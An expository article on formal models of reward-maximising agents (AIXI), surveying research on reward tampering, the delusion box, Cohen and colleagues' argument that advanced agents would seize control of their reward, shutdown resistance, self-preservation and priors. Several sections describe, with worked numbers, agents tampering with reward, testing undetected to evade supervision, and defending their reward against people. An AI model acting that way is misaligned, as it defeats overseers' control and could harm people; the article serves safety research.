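# Are reward-maximising agents safe? Results from formal models of general intelligence

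## The formal agent and what it would mean for it to be safe

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of a generally intelligent agent. It is a model of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from a numerical score, called reward, rather than from instructions. AIXI starts by treating every environment that a computer could simulate as a possible description of its world, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices exactly. But its definition fits on one line, so people can prove theorems about it. Some of these theorems concern safety, such as whether the agent would take control of its own score or let people switch it off.

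In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combined the state of its battery and body with reward and punishment from teachers. He asked whether it would hack its reward system or threaten a teacher to get more reward, and whether pure reward maximisers are psychopaths or might turn out to be friendly. He guessed at some of the answers and described much of the subject as unexplored, but he argued that a completely formal agent makes definite answers possible. A definite answer requires an exact definition of the agent, and then a definition of what would count as safe.

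### Actions, observations and rewards

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are its motor movements and the data packets it sends. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

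Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reason that an agent needs some way to find out what its goal is, and that language demands too much of most agents. A reward, which is a single signal of how good the present situation is, can serve instead, as treats do for an animal in training.

The history is the whole exchange so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}.$$

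A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action after any history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each next observation and reward after any history and action. Multiplied together, step after step, they fix the probability of every possible course of events:

$$\underbrace{\pi(a_1)\;\nu(o_1 r_1 \mid a_1)}_{\text{step 1}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\pi(a_2 \mid h_{<2})\;\nu(o_2 r_2 \mid h_{<2}\, a_2)}_{\text{step 2}} \;\times\; \cdots$$

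These definitions omit most of the assumptions of ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent may see only part of the state of the world, the next observation may depend on something that happened a million steps ago, and the agent may be unable to undo a mistake. Leike contrasts this with the Atari video games that researchers used as a benchmark, where the agent can start again after losing, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may never be able to learn from the mistake.

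"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, and the explorer draws level only at step 640. Which is better depends on how much the future counts. A discount function settles this by giving the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \ge 0$, with weights that add up to a finite number. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history is then

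$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k .$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps value between 0 and 1, the range of a single reward. The usual choice is $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 when it is ten steps away and about 0.004 when it is a hundred steps away, so the agent effectively looks about 20 steps ahead. For example, in a game where the agent guesses how many heads two fair coins will show and earns 1 for a correct guess, always guessing one head has value 1/2 and always guessing two has value 1/4.

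The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from a given history. If the agent knew the true environment, conventionally $\mu$, it would only have to plan. But it has to learn $\mu$ while acting in it.

### The universal prior and AIXI

A Bayesian agent puts a weighted mixture of candidates in the place of the environment it does not know:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu .$$

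AIXI's candidates are all the computable environments. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all get the same weight. Hutter took his weights from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Environment $\nu$ gets weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ on some fixed universal computer. Each additional bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it, while a typical record of a trillion coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself.

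*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an equivalent construction that helps explain the exponent. The universal computer is given random bits as its program, and each output has some probability of being produced. Any particular program of length $\ell$ has probability $2^{-\ell}$ of being drawn, so outputs with short programs are probable. Because some programs stop producing output, the probabilities of the next observation and reward can add up to less than one, in which case the distribution is called a semimeasure. The missing probability can be interpreted as the end of the environment or the death of the agent, though Leike and Hutter regard it as mainly a technical trick.

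The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend it with a question from intelligence tests, "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, yet people answer 10, and the tests mark 10 as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a foundation. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer.

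AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$ under this prior. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter writes it in one line:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal computer, $q$ is a program for it and $\ell(q)$ is the length of that program. The last sum runs over all programs that, given the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$. The part of this string before step $t$ is what the agent has seen, and the part from step $t$ on is one possible future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. Programs that contradict the past drop out of the sum, which is the only way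 the agent learns.

Everything further left in the formula is planning. The sums average over what the environment might return, and the maxima pick the best response. They alternate because the agent will choose each later action only after seeing the results of the earlier ones. The outermost $\arg\max$ gives the action to take now. Each $q$ is deterministic, but the formula still covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

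### One update and one choice

Sorting programs into those that fit the past and those that do not is the deterministic case of Bayes' rule. For environments that involve chance, the weight of $\nu$ after a history is its prior weight times the probability that $\nu$ gave to the observations and rewards so far, divided by the probability that the whole mixture gave to them. The value of a policy in the mixture is then the weighted average of its values in the candidates:

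$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) .$$

Here is an invented case with only two candidates. The agent has a left lever and a right lever.

| Environment | Shortest description | Weight, scaled to sum to 1 | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 0.8 | reward 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | reward 0.5, always |
| B | 12 bits | 0.2 | reward 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | reward 0.5, always |

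B needs two more bits than A, so it starts with a quarter of A's weight, which makes the weights 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Suppose the agent has one step left. The expected reward is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$ for the left lever and 0.5 for the right, so the agent pulls the right one. Now suppose instead that, before this last step, it has already pulled the left lever once and received a reward of 1. This event had probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B, so the new weights are $0.08/0.26 \approx 0.31$ for A and $0.18/0.26 \approx 0.69$ for B. The left lever's expected reward is now about $0.31 \times 0.1 + 0.69 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65$, so the agent pulls it again.

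The agent may pull the left lever first because, over a longer life, the alternating sums and maxima also include the value of what it learns. If it has five steps or fewer to live (with no discounting), the right lever is still the best first pull. With six or more, the best plan starts with the left lever. If that pull brings no reward, an agent with only a few steps left switches to the right lever, while an agent with hundreds left tries the left one again, because B might still be true. Exploration needs no separate rule, but the agent explores only when doing so raises expected total reward under its current weights. An agent that starts with the right lever learns nothing from that pull, because A and B agree about that lever.

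### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system whatever. Informally, they equate intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. The formal version takes the value of a policy in every computable environment and adds these values up with the universal weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu} .$$

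Instead of discounting rewards, this measure admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and value plays the same role. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it succeeds in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation scores higher.

AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined as the policy that maximises value in the mixture $\xi$. At the start, before there is any history, this value equals the weighted sum of the policy's values across environments. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment. An agent specialised for one environment can beat AIXI there, but no agent can beat AIXI's weighted average. The weights depend on the universal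 computer used to define the prior, so the ranking of agents does too.

### Why study an agent that nobody can run

Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settle on the right one, but there is no general method for telling when they have settled. So these agents are meant as models of rational behaviour, not as efficient algorithms, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter put it in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017). Leike likewise takes AIXI as a description of what a strong AI does, leaving aside how it learns and approximates. He does not think anyone should build strong AI this way, and he noted in 2016 that neural networks easily outperformed the existing approximations of AIXI.

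An agent with infinite computing power still has to find out what world it is in and decide how much to risk in finding out. Unlimited search solves chess, but it does not solve this more general problem. A model that ignores limits on computation therefore keeps the part of the problem that matters for safety.

AIXI has also become more relevant as AI systems have become more capable. Forecasts of superintelligence usually extend present trends, but Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, point out that future systems may look very different from such extrapolations. AIXI offers another approach by describing a theoretical upper limit on intelligence. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, add that large neural networks show a bias towards simple explanations, of which AIXI's prior is an idealised form. These are reasons to study AIXI, but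 they do not justify applying every theorem about it to a trained model. The gap between theory and practice is wide, partly because the formal loop between agent and environment places the agent outside the world it acts on.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

An agent hacks its reward when it gets high reward in a way that its designer did not intend. It tampers with its reward when it does so by altering the process that produces or delivers the reward. For example, a cleaning robot might have a reward module that counts the dirt a ceiling camera can see. If the robot sweeps the dirt under the carpet, it hacks its reward but does not tamper, because the module works as built and the designer chose a poor measure of cleanliness. If the robot overwrites the number that the module sends out, it tampers. Putting a poster in front of the lens is a borderline case, because it depends on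 whether the camera's line of sight counts as part of the reward process.

Older texts usually call tampering "wireheading". Leike traces the word to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' reward centre through an implanted wire. Usage varies. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists "reward gaming" and "reward corruption" as separate parts of the problem of giving an agent the right goals, while Ebtekar and Cohen mention wireheading and reward hacking together.

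The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better measure of dirt, such as one that weighs the carpet, prevents the carpet trick, but no measure helps against a robot that can overwrite the result. The formalism so far does not distinguish these two behaviours from each other or from honest cleaning. Value counts $r_t$ regardless of what caused it, and no symbol in the AIXI equation represents what the designer intended.

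### Four senses of "safe"

To ask whether such an agent is safe, we therefore have to extend the model with a reward process that actions can alter, an off switch, a danger or an overseer. Published results concern four properties, and an agent can have one of them without the others.

A safe agent does not tamper with its reward. To test this, we need an environment in which some actions change how the reward is produced, and we need to label the histories in which that change has happened. We can then check whether the agent's policy leads to those histories when it could have avoided them.

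A different property is that the agent does not seek power or resist shutdown. Everitt and colleagues list self-preservation and acquiring resources among the goals that help with almost any other goal, which is why people expect these behaviours even from agents that nobody designed to be hostile. They use "corrigibility" for the opposite disposition, cooperating when people try to correct a mistake in the agent's design. A theorem about this property needs an environment that contains a way to switch the agent off and at least one action that makes doing so harder or easier.

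Safety can also mean avoiding traps, situations from which the agent can never recover the value it could have had. Entering a trap lowers the optimal value $V^{*}_{\mu}$, and no later policy can restore it. No learner can avoid traps in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty \$10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?". A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any intelligent player says yes without hesitation, but on the thirteenth the man shoots whoever says it. Legg and Hutter insist that "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee its own safety without some outside guidance.

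The last property is that the agent is never the first to do something a trusted mentor would not do. The mentor is a policy, human or artificial, that can take over from the agent. Ebtekar and Cohen formalise this by considering events that a short program can recognise in the history, and requiring that the agent's own optimising policy never bring about such an event before a mentor has done so. An advantage of this standard is that nobody needs to write down a list of harms. However, it is only as good as the mentor, and if the mentor tampers with the reward, the agent may do the same.

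The four can even conflict. Suppose a switched-off agent receives reward 0 forever. Shutdown is then a trap by the definition above, so an agent that excels at avoiding traps has a reason to keep people away from the off switch. By the same standard, successfully tampering with the reward to fix it at 1 forever puts the agent in the best possible state.

The definition of Legg–Hutter intelligence includes none of the four. Everitt and colleagues observe that it measures what matters for control, because when two agents of very different intelligence have incompatible goals, the more intelligent one will typically prevail. They also agree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The formula supports this view, since tampering or disabling an off switch raises $\Upsilon$ wherever it raises reward, and no mentor appears in the sum.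 Falling into a trap does lower the score, but only by the value lost times the weight of the environment. Since value never exceeds 1, even losing all value in an environment whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits lowers a policy's score by at most $2^{-1000}$.

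## Why a reward maximiser may take control of its reward

AIXI will tamper with its reward if it has an action that changes the reward process, and if that action has a higher expected reward, averaged over its weighted candidate environments, than doing the intended task. AIXI's definition doesn't determine whether either condition holds, so the answer depends on the environment and on what the agent has learnt about it. The published arguments differ mainly in how much they assume the agent knows at the start.

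According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before the formal work was done that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and would then no longer do what its users were trying to teach it through that channel.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), turned this suspicion into a formal set-up. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which plays the part of the real world, and a "delusion box" that sits between that world and the agent. At each step the agent outputs a pair $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment and $d_t$ is a program for the box. The inner environment responds with an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

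$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read or interfere with the box's program, so the agent has complete control over what reaches its sensors. The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can also have the box replace the reward with a 1. Ring and Orseau intend this to represent a real-world agent that reprograms the hardware that delivers its reward.

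They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because not all of them are rigorous theorems. The case of the reward maximiser is the simplest. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects per step without using one. If the agent programs the box to output 1, its value is at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, its value is at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward for honest work. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

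$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that earns 0.7 a step, the threshold is about 0.77. This is an upper limit, since less generous assumptions about honest work would make the agent switch earlier. The argument is weakest on how $P$ gets that high, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough, and AIXI explores only when exploring raises its expected reward.

Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that maximise something other than reward. One of these, the goal-seeking agent, gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations meet a fixed condition, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. The agent can use the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition. Suppose this sequence takes 5 steps and reaching the goal without the box takes 15. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent then uses the box as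 soon as $P$ exceeds $2^{5-15}$, about one in a thousand.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 each time it predicts its next input correctly. In a complicated world, it makes many errors before it learns the pattern. It makes fewer errors in learning only that a box exists, because all the environments with a box together have more prior weight than the true environment alone. It can then use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence for the rest of its life.

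Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box. It aims to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and an observation it wrote itself gives it no evidence about the inner world. Ring and Orseau argue only that the version that already knows the true environment will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, and they suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That suggestion goes further than their argument, which covers self-deception but not what such an agent might do to the world to learn about it.

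The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves when they use the box, because they have to replace their observations. The reward maximiser overwrites only its reward, which is one number in the observation, so it can still see, learn and plan. Ring and Orseau therefore think the comparison with human drug use fits it less well than it fits the other two.

### Two explanations for every reward

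By 2016 the incentive to tamper had become a premise for new designs. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, start from the claim that generally intelligent reinforcement learners have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and use it as a reason to replace reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, study an earlier stage, when a real agent has not been told what its reward depends on and has to work it out from experience.

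Michael Cohen, the first author, explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always a perfectly accurate measure of how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the measure has no flaws for the agent to exploit, any reward hacking that remains must be tampering.

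An intelligent agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Under the *box model*, the reward is the number on the display. Under the *camera model*, the reward is the number that the camera sees. (Cohen calls them the distal and the proximal model.) As long as nothing has come between the display and the lens, the two models have made exactly the same predictions. By Bayes' rule, their weights therefore keep the ratio they had in the prior:

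$$\frac{w(\text{camera} \mid h_{<t})}{w(\text{box} \mid h_{<t})} = \frac{w_{\text{camera}}}{w_{\text{box}}}.$$

A billion further steps of ordinary experience would not change this ratio. The agent therefore has only its prior to rely on for this question, however much it learns about the rest of the world.

The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The box model predicts a reward equal to the number on the display, and the camera model predicts a reward of 1. In this set-up the agent will receive a reward of 1, which rules out the box model if the display shows a different number.

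An asymmetry in which models the agent can rule out favours tampering. The camera model belongs to a family of models, each of which equates reward with the number at a different point on the path from the display to the agent, such as the lens, a wire or a memory cell. An experiment could refute the lens model if the designers had taken the reward from another point. But the reward the agent receives always equals the number at the end of the path, so no observation can refute the model that equates reward with that number. This is what Cohen and colleagues mean when they conclude that an agent can never distinguish the message from what the message is about.

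One of the interviewers proposes training the mistake away by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those numbers did not count. Cohen replies that the "did not count" signal must also reach the agent somehow, for example through a button. A slightly amended camera model, which predicts that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button, then fits the training data as well as the box model does. The amendment makes the camera model a little longer. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether many such interventions could make the camera model so much more complicated than the box model that an agent would ignore it.

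### The six assumptions

The fact that an agent cannot rule out a hypothesis is not enough to show that it would seize control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues use six assumptions about advanced agents to reach that conclusion.

1. *A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do.* People have thought of the camera model, so the agent will think of it too. Cohen's example is an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. It cannot do well unless it spends the first few rounds finding out what the score depends on.

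2. *An advanced agent is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.* This assumption turns a mere hypothesis into a reason to experiment. It does not mean that the agent tests everything. If one explanation is a billion times more probable than the other and only five rewards are still to come, the rational course is to leave the question alone. Cohen considers the assumption likely for ordinary designs but not inevitable, since he has designed an agent that violates it.

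3. *The agent has no large prior bias against the camera model.* How much weight the camera model gets depends on the setting. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a very short theory, while the rival theory has to describe a planet, a computer on it and a simulated game inside the computer. Cohen expects the assumption to fail there. An agent that does economically useful work in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, and for it the camera model adds little.

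4. *Both models agree that an experiment to tell them apart would be cheap.* The agent must expect to lose little even if the box model is right. Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent can usually find a cheap test, but the assumption fails for agents that care only about the next few rewards, because even a short experiment then takes up much of the time that counts.

5. *If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough different actions can probably do it.* What matters here is permanent control of the reward channel, protected against everyone who might want to restore it.

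6. *A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.* The weaker players are the people who would like to switch the agent off, or who need the same resources for something else.

AIXI satisfies assumptions 1 and 2 by construction, because its mixture contains every computable environment and it accounts for the value of information when it plans. The other four assumptions concern the agent's surroundings and how long the agent cares about them.

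Only part of this argument is proved. Bayes' rule implies that undisturbed experience leaves the ratio of the two models unchanged, and the innermost camera model is defined in a way that makes it impossible to refute. We can calculate whether a test is worthwhile once we have the probabilities and losses. The six assumptions are judgements, which Cohen defends with examples and appeals to plausibility. He told Hear This Idea that the argument works by pushing the uncertainty about how things will go into the assumptions. That is a fair description, and an especially large share of the uncertainty is in assumption 5. It relies on inferring that a plan exists from the lack of a proof that it doesn't, so anyone who doubts that a takeover is possible has to supply an argument first.

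The argument also applies when the agent receives information about its goal in a form other than a number. Cohen and colleagues extend it to assistance games, where the agent learns its goal from a human's actions. Researchers also disagree about whether trained systems pursue reward at all, but that is a separate question.

### When a test pays

An invented example shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the camera model. Tampering earns 1 at every step for ever if the camera model is true, and 0 if it is false. The agent can test the camera model in one step and undo the test.

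Honest work for ever has value 0.7. An agent that tests first gets value 1 if the camera model is true. If the model is false, the agent loses one step and then goes back to work, which is worth $0.99 \times 0.7 = 0.693$. With $p = 0.1$, the value of testing is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.693 \approx 0.724.$$

The agent runs the test even though it is 90 per cent sure that the test will fail. As with the two levers earlier, it risks losing one step for a chance to increase its reward at every later step.

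With $h$ for the honest reward, testing breaks even when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,h}{1-h},$$

which here gives $p \approx 2.3$ per cent. We can translate this into program lengths. Under the universal prior each extra bit halves a model's weight, so if these two models were the only candidates, the camera model could be about five bits longer than the box model and still be worth testing. Making the horizon ten times longer adds a little over three bits. For a hundred extra bits, which is perhaps the situation of the chess program, the agent would have to look roughly $10^{30}$ steps ahead. This puts a scale on assumption 3. What counts as a "large" bias depends on how patient the agent is.

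Whether the test is reversible matters even more. Suppose a failed test sets the agent back more than one step, for example because its owners notice and suspend it without reward for a while.

| Steps lost if the test fails | Value of testing at $p = 0.1$ | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.670 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.331 | 60% |
| All of them | 0.100 | 70% |

At $p = 0.1$ the agent accepts a loss of up to four steps but not five. If the test is irreversible, the agent has to be at least 70 per cent sure of the camera model. This is close to the 77 per cent in Ring and Orseau's bound because they also compare using the box with not using it, without considering a quick trial.

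The chance of getting caught has a similar effect. Suppose a one-step test might lead people to shut the agent down permanently, whatever the test's result. At $p = 0.1$, a shutdown risk of about 3.3 per cent is enough to deter the agent. Close supervision can therefore work as long as the agent cannot run the test undetected. Cohen doubts that human operators could foresee and block every easy test that a much more capable agent might devise.

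The 10 per cent in this example is the agent's probability, and it determines only whether the agent tries the test. It is misleading for the designers, who know where the reward comes from. If the reward comes from the camera and the agent can cover the lens, the test is certain to succeed.

### What the agent does afterwards

Nobody in this debate expects an agent that has found such a shortcut to return to its intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) already remarked that such an agent "won't be inclined to stop". The disagreement is about what else the agent might do. It could become passive, in which case the designers have lost little more than a useful machine, or it could keep acting in the world to make sure that nobody ever takes the reward away.

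The example above quietly favoured the second answer by letting successful tampering pay 1 for ever. It pays for ever only if nobody repairs the camera. Let $\delta$ be the chance, at each step, that someone ends the arrangement and leaves the agent with reward 0 from then on. The value of tampering is then

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1 per cent risk per step, the value of tampering is about 0.50, less than the 0.7 from honest work, so the agent would leave the camera alone even if it were certain of the camera model. Tampering has a higher value than honest work only when the risk is below about 0.43 per cent per step. Its value rises to 0.91 at a risk of 0.1 per cent and to 0.99 at 0.01 per cent.

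On these numbers, an agent that cannot protect its reward has good reason to behave well, so we learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do if it could protect its reward. Once an agent has tampered, it can increase its value only by lowering $\delta$. Time spent on defences no longer reduces its reward, as it did before tampering, because every step now gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does.

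Cohen makes this argument in general form. The interviewers ask him why an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets would not simply change a few lines of its own code, which must be easier than taking over the world. He answers that an agent that only sets a memory cell to the maximum can still predict that people will notice and shut it down the next day, so no model of the world gives that plan nearly maximal long-term reward. If there is a plan that also keeps people away from the memory cell, it scores higher. He also rejects the suggestion that the agent might erase its memory of the bad times, because the agent chooses by expected future reward and forgetting does not raise it.

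Cohen also thinks that a maximiser would never finish protecting its reward. If some action lowers the chance of losing the reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, a maximiser takes it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes him as saying that the agent can always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors. The same article compares the agent with a heroin addict whose drug does not impair thinking. With assumptions 5 and 6 added, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), had said that an agent that took over the world and neutralised every threat could then secure maximal reward for itself. Where a person supplies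 the reward, the agent has to control that person too, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points to the resulting incentive to coerce or harm people.

The best-known demonstration seems to support the view that a reward maximiser may take control of its reward. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) built small versions of AIXI and related agents that run in a web browser. One demo puts a Bayesian reward maximiser in a grid maze with a dispenser that gives out reward and a "self-modification" tile that makes every later observation maximally rewarding. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, searches for the dispenser until the tile comes within that range, then heads straight for the tile. Aslanides reports that it then "loses interest in doing anything useful".

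The agent tampers with its reward and then becomes idle. Nothing in this maze can undo the modification, so every action after it has the same value. The agent may look content, but its idleness only reflects a tie between actions. In the formula above, $\delta$ is already 0. The demo confirms that a planner takes the shortcut once it can see it, but it cannot test whether the agent would defend the shortcut, because there is nobody to defend it against.

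In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau add a threat to the agent by placing its program in the inner environment, which can overwrite it. They define a *survival agent*, which gets utility 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They then consider a special case where the only possible replacement for the reward maximiser's code is a "simpleton" that always makes the delusion box output a reward of 0. With its original code, the reward maximiser uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, and with the simpleton's code it gets 0. Its reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, so the two agents behave the same way if they both know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect the learning versions to do the same in the limit.

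The equivalence between a reward maximiser and a survival agent is the most exact result on the question, but it supports continued activity more than endless growth. A survival agent does only what keeps its code safe, which may be very little. Ring and Orseau show that in some environments it will even stop exploring. If an action deletes the agent's code for one step, the agent eventually stops trying that action for good, even if it has since become harmless. For a goal-seeking agent that wants to use the delusion box undisturbed, they list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach a safe state. These would affect people very differently, and the equivalence does not determine which one a reward maximiser would choose.

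Cohen notes that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward for ever has reason to avoid doing things nobody has done before, because they might go wrong. He uses this to explain why the agent would not take its own computer apart. A new fortress wall might also go wrong, so a maximiser adds one only if it expects the wall to remove more risk than it introduces. The definition of the agent does not determine whether that would remain true until no energy was left for farming, which is an empirical question about threats and defences.

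Rival agents might not stop such an agent either. The interviewers suggest a world with several agents of similar ability, or with weaker agents assigned to watch the strongest one. Cohen replies that the watchers would also take control of their own rewards if they could, so the strongest agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own. For example, a defence against comets would protect both, and neither side has much to gain from a fight. He accepts that two agents with exactly opposed goals might block each other, but he expects this to end as soon as one of them gains any advantage.

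It has not been proved in general that an agent would still preserve itself and acquire resources after tampering with its reward. Hutter, a co-author of the 2022 paper, reportedly treated this as a conjecture in a 2024 talk and invited PhD students to prove or disprove it. The maze in AIXIjs is a counterexample, so the conjecture is false without further conditions. A theorem would have to assume that something can still take the reward away, that more resources always make this less likely, and that the agent is patient enough to care about the difference. With $\gamma = 0.99$, eliminating a risk of 0.01 per cent per step raises value by only 0.01, and even a slight loss of reward or a slight danger in the attempt would cancel the gain.

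## What the optimality theorems leave open

AIXI is optimal by construction, since it maximises value in its own mixture of environments. Even leaving aside its effects on people, how well it does by the standard of its own reward depends on the weights in that mixture. Researchers have designed agents that depend less on these weights, but those agents have to take risks that AIXI can avoid.

Here is an invented example. At every step an agent walks through one of two doors.

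| World | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Good world | reward 0.5 | reward 0.9 |
| Trap world | reward 0.5 | reward 0 from then on, whatever the agent does |

The agent cannot detect the trap before it first uses the right door, because both worlds produce the same history until then. Let $p$ be the agent's weight on the good world. The left door has value 0.5 and the right door has value $0.9p$, so the best choice by the agent's own weights is to go right if $p$ is above 5/9 and left if it is below. With $p = 0.6$ in the trap world, the agent walks into the trap on its first step. With $p = 0.5$ in the good world, it goes left for ever, because its experience with the left door never changes $p$, and it gets 0.4 less per step than it would by going right.

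### A prior that makes AIXI follow any policy

The weights depend on the universal computer, or universal machine, that measures the length of programs. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that the choice can matter much more for AIXI. For any computable policy $\pi$, they construct a universal prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected reward from $\pi$ stays above a small threshold $\varepsilon$.

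The construction first defines a new environment $\nu$ from a policy $\pi$, here "always go left", and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. As long as the agent goes left, $\nu$ gives every observation and reward the same probability as $\xi$. After the first step to the right, the reward is always 0, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Since $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ is already in the class of environments that AIXI considers.

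The next step is to mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Leike and Hutter call a prior universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight and the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture $\xi'$ meets this definition because it still contains everything in $\xi$.

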